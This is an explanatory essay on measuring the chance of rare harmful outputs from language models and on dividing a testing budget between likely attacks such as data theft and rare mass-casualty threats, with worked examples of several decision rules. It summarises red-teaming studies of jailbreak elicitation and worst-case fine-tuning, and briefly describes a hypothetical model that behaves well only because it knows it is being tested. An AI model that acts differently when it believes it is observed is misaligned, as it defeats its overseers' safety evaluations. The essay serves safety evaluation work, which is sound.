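Testers can learn more from a test that finds no failures by measuring how close each query came to causing one. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow predictably with the size of the set.

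The method fits a straight line to the ten riskiest queries in the test, after transforming both scales with logarithms, and extends the line to a larger number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a $10^{-6}$ chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in a thousand has a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. Testers can make this forecast without observing any failures.

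Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, with machine-written queries asking for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the riskiest query, 72% were within that range across all the test sizes they tried. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. A tenfold error is large, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty that remains about a one-in-a-million failure after a test that finds no failures.

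The forecasts also helped somewhat in deciding how to spend a testing budget. Jones and colleagues asked whether a tester should buy many attack prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the choice changed the result by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

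Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which a program can read from the model's probabilities. Measuring the chance of any useful harmful answer requires asking each query hundreds of times. The largest deployments in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the test, but a company may need to forecast from thousands of queries to billions. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt, so it is better suited to accidents and crude misuse than to a patient attacker.

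### Estimating the chance without seeing a failure

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. In its illustration, a model acts catastrophically only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the chance is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. Sampling could not measure a probability this small, but someone who understood the model's workings could calculate it. The result depends on the assumption of independence, because if the 20 features were always active together, the chance would be one in a hundred.

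The group hopes such estimates could expose a model that behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. A model like that would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its chance of acting catastrophically would be much higher than an honest model's. Even if both chances were too small to observe, a rough estimate of each would be enough to tell the two models apart.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two kinds of method on very small language models. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a source in which failures are more common and corrects for the difference. Suppose testers make every failing input 10,000 times as common as it is in normal use and see ten failures in 1,000 draws. The observed rate is 1%, so the estimated true rate is 1% divided by 10,000, or one in a million. The second, activation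 extrapolation, records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that activity would reach a level that produces the failure.

Wu and Hilton used over 4 billion samples to establish the true probabilities of the outputs they chose, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could then run the model only about 65,000 times. Both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find failing inputs, so it can miss the same failures as a red team. The Alignment Research Center says its own approach has not yet outperformed importance sampling.

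*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if one input in ten gets the model a step closer to the failure, one in ten of those gets it another step closer, and so on for six steps, the chance of the failure is one in a million. On the same small models, this method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A team testing for disasters might reasonably prefer the older method, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed catastrophe.

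In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated how the spread of possible inputs changes as it passes through each layer of a network, without running any samples. Using about as much computing power as 5,700 samples would take, they estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. The networks were small and untrained, with random weights, and Wu and colleagues expect that trained networks will need further methods.

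None of these methods is ready to certify a commercial model. The small language models in Wu and Hilton's tests counted as failing when they produced one particular word fragment, which a developer could filter out. A real disaster may involve a long series of actions. The calculation also needs a program that recognises catastrophic behaviour reliably, and the Alignment Research Center says it doesn't know how to build one.

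### Testing a necessary step

Testers can also study a more common event that must happen before the disaster can. A disaster can't be more likely than a step the attacker must complete to cause it. For example, nobody can run a million attempts at a biological attack, but researchers can measure whether AI helps people with laboratory work.

Testing safeguards separately gains nothing over testing the whole system unless the testers have a reason to think the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a thief must get past three safeguards to steal a model, and each one stops all of 1,000 test attacks. The upper bound on each one's failure rate is then 0.3%. Multiplying the three bounds gives about 27 in a billion, but one trick, such as using a stolen administrator's password, might defeat all three safeguards. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a 2020 result for components that may fail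 together in any way. In this example, it gives a bound of 0.1%, the same as 3,000 tests of the whole system with no failures.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested a step of this kind in a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some safeguards switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

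The trial doesn't show that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, though this was an additional analysis, not the trial's main measure.

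The participants were also unlike the people a company should worry about most. They were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. A single unusually capable or persistent person could cause a disaster. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, and the models they used are now more than a year old. However, they supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

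OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Its researchers trained a private copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Overall, the modified model performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, it was slightly ahead of the other open models they tested. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field.

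In Kaur's terms, this kind of test raises the chance of catching a dangerous model, so a null result is stronger evidence than one from a fixed list of prompts. A model is also unlikely to pass merely by refusing to answer. But OpenAI built the model, ran the tests and set the threshold, and it had an interest in releasing the model. The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give those models the same extra training. The result also depends on what attackers could do in 2025, and someone with better training methods can still modify a copy downloaded that year.

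A test of a necessary step in an attack is stronger evidence when the model fails than when it succeeds. If the model can't help with a step that every attacker needs help with, attackers can't succeed by relying on it for now. A model that can help is weaker evidence, because the attacker may still fail at the next step. The model's failure also doesn't stop an attacker who has another route, such as hiring a trained biologist.

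## How to divide a test budget between likely attacks and rare disasters

A developer who ranks threats by expected loss will usually have her testers look for data theft, while one who worries about catastrophe will want some testers to work on rare disasters. How far these aims conflict depends on whose losses the developer counts and how well she knows the probabilities.

Suppose she has 100 tester-days to divide between attack A (the data theft from the earlier examples) and a new threat D, in which someone uses the model to help kill many people. The numbers are again invented, and one unit of harm could be a million dollars. Without testing, data theft would do about 12 units of harm every year. A mass-casualty attack would do 10,000. Her best guess is that such an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, so its expected yearly loss is 1. A pessimistic estimate of 1 in 100 makes the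 expected loss 100.

Each day of testing, with the repairs that follow, removes about 2% of the loss that remains. After $t$ days, a fraction $e^{-t/50}$ is left, which is 37% after 50 days and 14% after 100. If D gets $d$ of the days and its untested loss is $L$, the total expected loss is

$$12\,e^{-(100-d)/50}+L\,e^{-d/50}$$

On the best guess, $L=1$ and D should get no days, because even the hundredth day on data theft saves about 0.033, while the first day on D would save only 0.020. On the pessimistic estimate, $L=100$ and D should get all 100 days, because the hundredth day on D saves 0.27, while the first day on data theft would save only 0.24. Which of these opposite plans the rule gives depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

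The example assumes that testing doesn't change which attacks people attempt. The developer could still use a security game to divide the days she sets aside for data theft tests among different criminal attacks.

### Whose losses count

Part of the conflict exists only because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose the developer's company is worth 200 and would have to pay for all the data theft itself. The company's expected loss from D is then 0.02 a year on the best guess and 2 on the pessimistic estimate. Even if the developer were certain that the pessimistic estimate was right, she would give D only about 5 of the 100 days, but she would give it all 100 if she also counted the victims' losses.

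This disagreement disappears once both sides count the same losses, and legal evaluation requirements push companies in that direction. But counting everyone's losses doesn't always change the plan. Under the best-guess estimate, it raises D's expected loss from 0.02 to 1, which is still below the 1.6 that D must exceed to justify even one day of testing.

Two difficulties remain. The first is that the developer doesn't know which estimate is right, and she will learn little about this from test suites of the size Kaur examined.

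The second is that an average loss can look affordable even when a single attack would bankrupt the company, which is why Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model. D has an expected loss of only 1 unit a year, but the attack would do 10,000 units of harm to a company worth 200.

### Finding out before defending

The developer could also spend some of her time finding out which estimate is right. The value of information is how much her expected loss falls if she chooses her plan after learning something instead of before.

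Let $q$ be the probability she gives to the pessimistic estimate. The expected loss from D is then $1+99q$, and whenever the best split gives each threat some of the time, D's share is

$$d=25\left(2+\ln\frac{1+99q}{12}\right)$$

The next table shows this share and the value of learning the truth first. The last column applies if the test settles the question but repairs nothing, and if the days it takes come out of the same 100.

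| Chance that the pessimistic estimate is right | Best number of days for D | Value of learning the truth first | Longest test worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.4 | 10 days |
| 1% | 5 | 0.7 | 18 days |
| 5% | 32 | 2.4 | 37 days |
| 20% | 64 | 4.4 | 37 days |
| 50% | 86 | 4.0 | 21 days |

In the first row, D isn't worth even one day of defence, but a test of D would be worth running if it took up to 10 days. The test would usually confirm the developer's best guess, and she would have lost a few days of defence against data theft. But in one case out of 200, she would learn that she was about to leave an expected loss of 100 unaddressed.

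At 5%, her expected loss is 6.2 if she has to choose now and 3.8 if she can first learn the truth at no cost, so the information is worth 2.4. It is worth less when she is nearly sure of either estimate, because learning the truth would probably not change her plan much.

Real tests make mistakes, so suppose a 10-day test detects the pessimistic case 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A null result would lower the chance of the pessimistic case from 5% to about 1%, and D would then get less than one of the remaining 90 days. The test saves 1.2 after accounting for the days it uses, compared with 2.0 for a perfect test of the same length. A set of fixed prompts with an evidence ratio of 1.3 to 1, like the weakest of Kaur's procedures, would only lower D's share from 32 days to 27.

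Information is worthless unless it can change a decision. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply this principle, familiar from Brown and Cox, to repairs. If the developer has already assigned her staff for the year and will release the model whatever the test shows, the value of the test's information falls from 2.4 to zero. The information is also worthless if repairs are free and unlimited, since she would fix everything anyway. It becomes valuable when she has to choose, for example when she can make only one of two repairs and needs to know which fault is worse.

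*Reliability of AI Agents* also offers some evidence on how long a test result stays useful. Zhang and Esposito used data from an AI system that conducts job interviews to estimate how fast its reliability drifted for reasons the company's records didn't explain. After about five weeks, the uncertainty from this drift was as large as the biggest change they had seen after an update. The estimate is imprecise and concerns everyday faults such as poor synchronisation of sound and picture, so developers can't use it to decide how often to repeat a test for biological weapons. But a developer who changes her model every month should not expect one evaluation to stay useful all year.

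*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it. Those decisions can include more than how to spend the remaining days. Suppose the developer could eliminate threat D by blocking all answers about biology, which would reduce usefulness by 5. At a 5% chance of the pessimistic case, that loss is too large to accept as a precaution, but she would accept it if a test confirmed the danger. Having this option raises the value of learning the truth from 2.4 to 3.4.

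### What different rules recommend

If the developer can't find out which estimate is right, she needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. The table compares six plans. A plan's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best plan under the correct estimate. The last column gives the probability of the pessimistic case at which minimising expected loss would give the same split.

| Rule | Days for D | Loss if the best guess is right | Loss if the pessimistic estimate is right | Largest regret | Implied chance of the pessimistic case |
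|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, using only the best guess | 0 | 2.6 | 101.6 | 76.1 | Below 0.6% |
| Fixed reserve of 20 days | 20 | 3.1 | 69.5 | 43.9 | 2.6% |
| Expected loss, with a 5% chance of the pessimistic case | 32 | 3.6 | 55.4 | 29.8 | 5% |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% of years | 63 | 6.0 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 19% |
| Minimax regret | 73 | 7.2 | 30.2 | 4.6 | 30% |
| Worst-case minimax | 100 | 12.1 | 25.5 | 9.5 | Above 89% |

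Some of these rules can be used without estimating a probability, but each leads to a split that only some probabilities would justify. A developer who thinks the pessimistic case has a 2% chance should hesitate to follow a rule that weights it as if it had a 30% chance.

### Minimising expected loss

Banks and colleagues favour an approach in which the developer would put a probability on the pessimistic case and minimise her expected loss. Her plan then depends heavily on that probability, which is a guess. Raising it from 0.5% to 5% increases the time for D from no days to a third of the budget, and no record of past disasters can show which figure is better. Someone who wants to keep the testers on data theft can easily argue for the lower figure.

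Moderate mistakes in the probability raise the expected loss less than the change in days suggests. If the developer believes 1% when 5% would be right, her expected loss is 7.2 instead of 6.2. If she believes 5% when 1% would be right, it is 4.1 instead of 3.6. Treating the best guess as certain is the serious mistake, because it leaves a loss of over 100 if the pessimistic estimate is right. A developer who refuses to state a probability still has to choose a split, and stating one lets colleagues challenge it.

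### Planning for the worst case

Under worst-case minimax, the developer chooses the plan whose worst possible loss is smallest. D is always more harmful under the pessimistic estimate, so she plans as if that estimate were true and spends all 100 days on D. If the best guess is right, her loss is 12.1, when it could have been 2.6.

Under this rule, whoever invents the most frightening scenario controls the whole budget. Evidence also has little effect. If a good test lowered the chance of the pessimistic case from 5% to 0.1%, D would still get all 100 days, because the case would still be on the list.

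An intelligent attacker looks for the worst case, which is a good argument for the rule when he chooses among attacks that all work. But the main uncertainty about D is whether the model knows enough to help him, and he can't choose that. The developer could consider only scenarios with a credible explanation of how the harm would happen, much as American environmental rules once did. This would exclude pure inventions, but a scenario that just met the standard would still take the entire budget.

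### Limiting regret

Minimax regret chooses the plan with the smallest possible regret. As D gets more days, the developer's regret rises if the best guess is right and falls if the pessimistic estimate is right. The two are equal when

$$99\,e^{-d/50}=25.5-2.6$$

which gives $d\approx73$. Her regret is then 4.6 in either case. That is also the most that learning the truth could be worth to her at any probability, so she should never pay more than 4.6 for it.

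*Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) shows why a defender might prefer this to planning for the worst case. Its example has three targets and one guard, and the defender knows the attacker's payoffs only within wide ranges.

| Target | Defender's result if attacked without a guard | Defender's result if attacked with a guard | Coverage under the worst-case rule | Coverage under minimax regret |
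|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | −6 | 100% | 34% |
| 2 | −6 | 5 | 0% | 44% |
| 3 | −5 | 3 | 0% | 22% |

The worst-case rule keeps the guard at target 1 because the largest loss could happen there, even though guarding it improves the result by only 1 point. If the attacker strikes target 2, the defender loses 6 when she could have gained 5, a regret of 11. Minimax regret spreads the guard's time over all three targets, which reduces the largest regret to 6.2.

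The economist Charles Manski has long recommended similar diversification in public policy. In *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, Manski found that a planner using minimax regret would divide people between treatments in a large class of problems where the planner doesn't know which treatment is better. A doctor using the rule might give half of a group of similar patients one drug and half another. In a less technical account, Manski adds that a planner can learn from the results and change the shares over time. For the developer, this would mean spending some days on each threat at first, then shifting days between them as evidence comes in. Manski still focused on minimax regret in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025).

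Minimax regret is less extreme than planning for the worst case, but an invented scenario can still distort it. Raising the pessimistic loss from 100 to 1,000 increases D's share from 73 days to 97. The rule doesn't account for how likely each estimate is, so it can't discount a scenario that almost nobody believes.

A stranger problem is that adding an option the developer would reject can change her choice between two others. Suppose she can give D either 63 days or 100. The largest regret is 8.7 for 63 days and 6.2 for 100, so she chooses 100. Now suppose she can also give D no days. She rejects that option because its largest regret is 76.1. But it would do so well if the best guess were right that adding it raises the largest regret for 100 days to 9.5, and she now prefers 63.

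The developer can avoid the second problem in this example by considering every possible split from the start, so that no other split can be added later. The problem would return if she later added a different kind of option, such as delaying the release. The first problem is harder to avoid. She could apply minimax regret only to the range of estimates that informed people hold, but to choose that range she has to judge which estimates are too unlikely to count.

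The rule may be more useful for deciding what information to gather. Nguyen and colleagues designed a procedure for questioning an expert about whether the attacker's payoffs at a target are in the upper or lower half of their possible ranges. Each question is the one whose answer should reduce the largest regret the most. In simulated games with 20 targets, a fast version of the procedure lowered regret significantly faster than random questions did, but with five targets the methods differed little.

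The same idea applies whichever rule the developer uses. Under the expected-loss rule, with a 5% chance of the pessimistic case, learning that data theft costs 13 a year instead of 12 would move about two days of testing. Learning that the chance is 1% instead of 5% would move 27 days.

### Averaging over the worst years

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), for example, runs each automated system 100 times and averages the losses from the ten worst runs. A system can stay within its loss limit on average across all 100 runs but far exceed it in those ten.

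For the developer, each case is a year. Suppose she accepts the best guess and looks at the worst 5% of years. Average losses from data theft are about 12 in those years, as in any other. All the mass-casualty attacks fall in those years, so D's average loss there is 20, compared with 1 across all years. Minimising the total loss for the worst years gives D 63 days. This rule addresses the worry that an average can hide ruinous losses, a worry that would remain even if she knew every probability exactly.

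But the 5% is arbitrary. If she looked at the worst 10% of years, D would get 45 days, and if she looked at the worst 1%, it would get all 100. The rule also requires the probability of a disaster, which is the number she knows least about.

Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, uses a measure without a cutoff. It gives gradually more weight to bad outcomes, and a single number, $\theta$, sets how quickly the weight grows. In terms of losses, the certain loss that is as bad as a gamble is

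$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln E\!\left[e^{\theta\times\text{loss}}\right]$$

where $E$ is the average over possible outcomes. With $\theta=0.0001$, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000 is as bad as losing 1.7 for certain. With $\theta=0.001$, it is as bad as losing 1,164. Replacing the cutoff with $\theta$ therefore doesn't make the choice any less arbitrary.

In Sinha's experiments with data from a national park, attackers who disliked risk spread their attacks over more targets, so the defender had to move her patrols. A developer may therefore have to consider how cautious her opponents are as well as how cautious she wants to be.

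A better average over the worst cases doesn't always mean fewer disasters. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) compared programs trained to defend a simulated computer network. One that used conditional value at risk in training had a catastrophe in 9% of its runs, while two simpler programs had one in 3 of 200 runs (1.5%) and 1 of 100 runs (1%). Those last two counts are too small for the exact ratio to mean much. Another program, trained with a separate limit on operating costs, had no catastrophes even though the average of its worst tenth was much worse. A developer who cares most about avoiding a mass-casualty event should track its probability separately from the average over the worst cases.

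If someone calls her cutoff arbitrary, she can reasonably reply by calculating the split for several cutoffs. In the example, every cutoff of 10% or less gives D at least 45 days. Someone who wants to give D no days has to argue that a loss of 10,000 in one year is no worse than a loss of 1 in each of 10,000 years. A government that can spread losses over a whole country could defend that view, though it would be harder to justify to the people who would die.

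### Reserving a fixed number of days

A developer who distrusts all these calculations can reserve some days for D. Compared with spending none on D, reserving twenty days raises her expected loss by 0.47 if the best guess is right and lowers it by 32 if the pessimistic estimate is right. The reserve therefore lowers her expected loss overall if the pessimistic estimate has more than about a 1.4% chance of being right.

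The reserve does little harm because the last days spent on data theft achieve little. Losing the final 20 days raises the loss from data theft by 0.8, while the first 20 days on D remove a third of D's loss, however large it is. The reserve also stays at 20 days when someone describes a more frightening disaster, and ten invented disasters would have to share those days.

The calculation doesn't single out 20 days or any other size for the reserve. Compared with no reserve, 10 days are worthwhile if the pessimistic case has at least a 1% chance of being true, and 40 days if it has at least a 2.6% chance. Testers may also keep using all 20 days just because the budget includes them, even after a good test shows that the model can't help with any step of an attack. To avoid this, a developer can treat the reserve as a starting point and write down beforehand which results would raise or lower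 it.

A more serious objection is that the first days of testing may not be the most productive. Testing for biological misuse may require specialists, a laboratory and weeks of preparation before it produces any results. If the first 30 days on D achieved nothing, a reserve of 20 days would cost 0.8 and save nothing under either estimate. The developer would then do better to combine the reserves of several releases, or share the work with other companies, than to run a small test for each release.

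*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum summary of a finance paper by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, reports that an equal split comes close to the best worst-case result when all the options are about equally and highly uncertain. This is a better argument for dividing the reserve equally among several disasters the developer knows equally little about than for making the reserve larger. Data theft and mass-casualty attacks aren't equally uncertain, since she has years of records for the first and none for the second.

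Another reason to keep both kinds of testing comes from a model of how dangerous capabilities develop. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and suppose that AI systems gradually move up it. Evaluators want to know when a system passes level 5. The chance that they miss this altogether depends on how good their tests are at each level above it:

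$$P(\text{miss})=e^{-\sum_i k_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the width of one part of the scale and $k_i$ is the rate at which tests detect danger there. If the rate is 0.5 from level 5 to level 10, the chance of a miss is about 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because no one has funded harder tests, the chance rises to about 41%.

Paying only for the harder tests causes a different problem, because evaluators no longer see systems approaching the threshold and may have no safeguards ready when one crosses it. Bova and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget should cover both severe dangers and those close to what current systems can do. Their numbers are illustrative, and their model includes no false alarms or attackers. The model can't be used to set the shares, but it shows that testing for milder dangers can provide warning of worse ones, which is a reason to do it regardless of the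 milder dangers' own expected loss.

Designers of statistical tests use reserves too. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average of the worst runs with a limited number of queries. The method first spreads some queries evenly, then puts most of the rest where uncertainty affects the estimate most, keeping a reserve to spread evenly. The first round also shows whether focusing on bad outcomes is worthwhile, since a plan based on ordinary averages sometimes does just as well. A testing team could similarly start by briefly testing every threat on its list, then review how it divides the budget among them.

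### What evaluators say about their own budgets

Evaluators publish a fair amount about how they rank threats, but much less about how many days they spend testing each one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment of company policies, gave NVIDIA 50% for how it prioritises severe and probable risks. The assessors liked that the company ranks hazards by severity, likelihood and how controllable they are, but wanted it to publish and justify the score for each risk so that outsiders could check the ranking. NVIDIA got only 10% for how it uses red teams' findings, partly because its policy lacked open-ended testing that could reveal new kinds of risk.

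Teams can use advice from Sinha and colleagues, Microsoft's red team, OpenAI's 2025 framework and the EU's Code of Practice to decide what to test, in what order or for how long, but none of these sources specifies what share of a budget should go to rare disasters. Kim and colleagues don't specify it either, even though their 2026 proposal is about dividing evaluators' effort.

Public breakdowns of tester-days between common misuse and mass-casualty threats are hard to find. Counting published tests is a poor substitute, because an eight-week laboratory trial and an afternoon of prompts each count as one test. Outsiders could learn more from the number of days spent on each threat. If the developer in the example reported spending 2 of her 100 days on D, they could infer that she was acting as if the pessimistic estimate had less than a 1% chance of being right, and ask her why.
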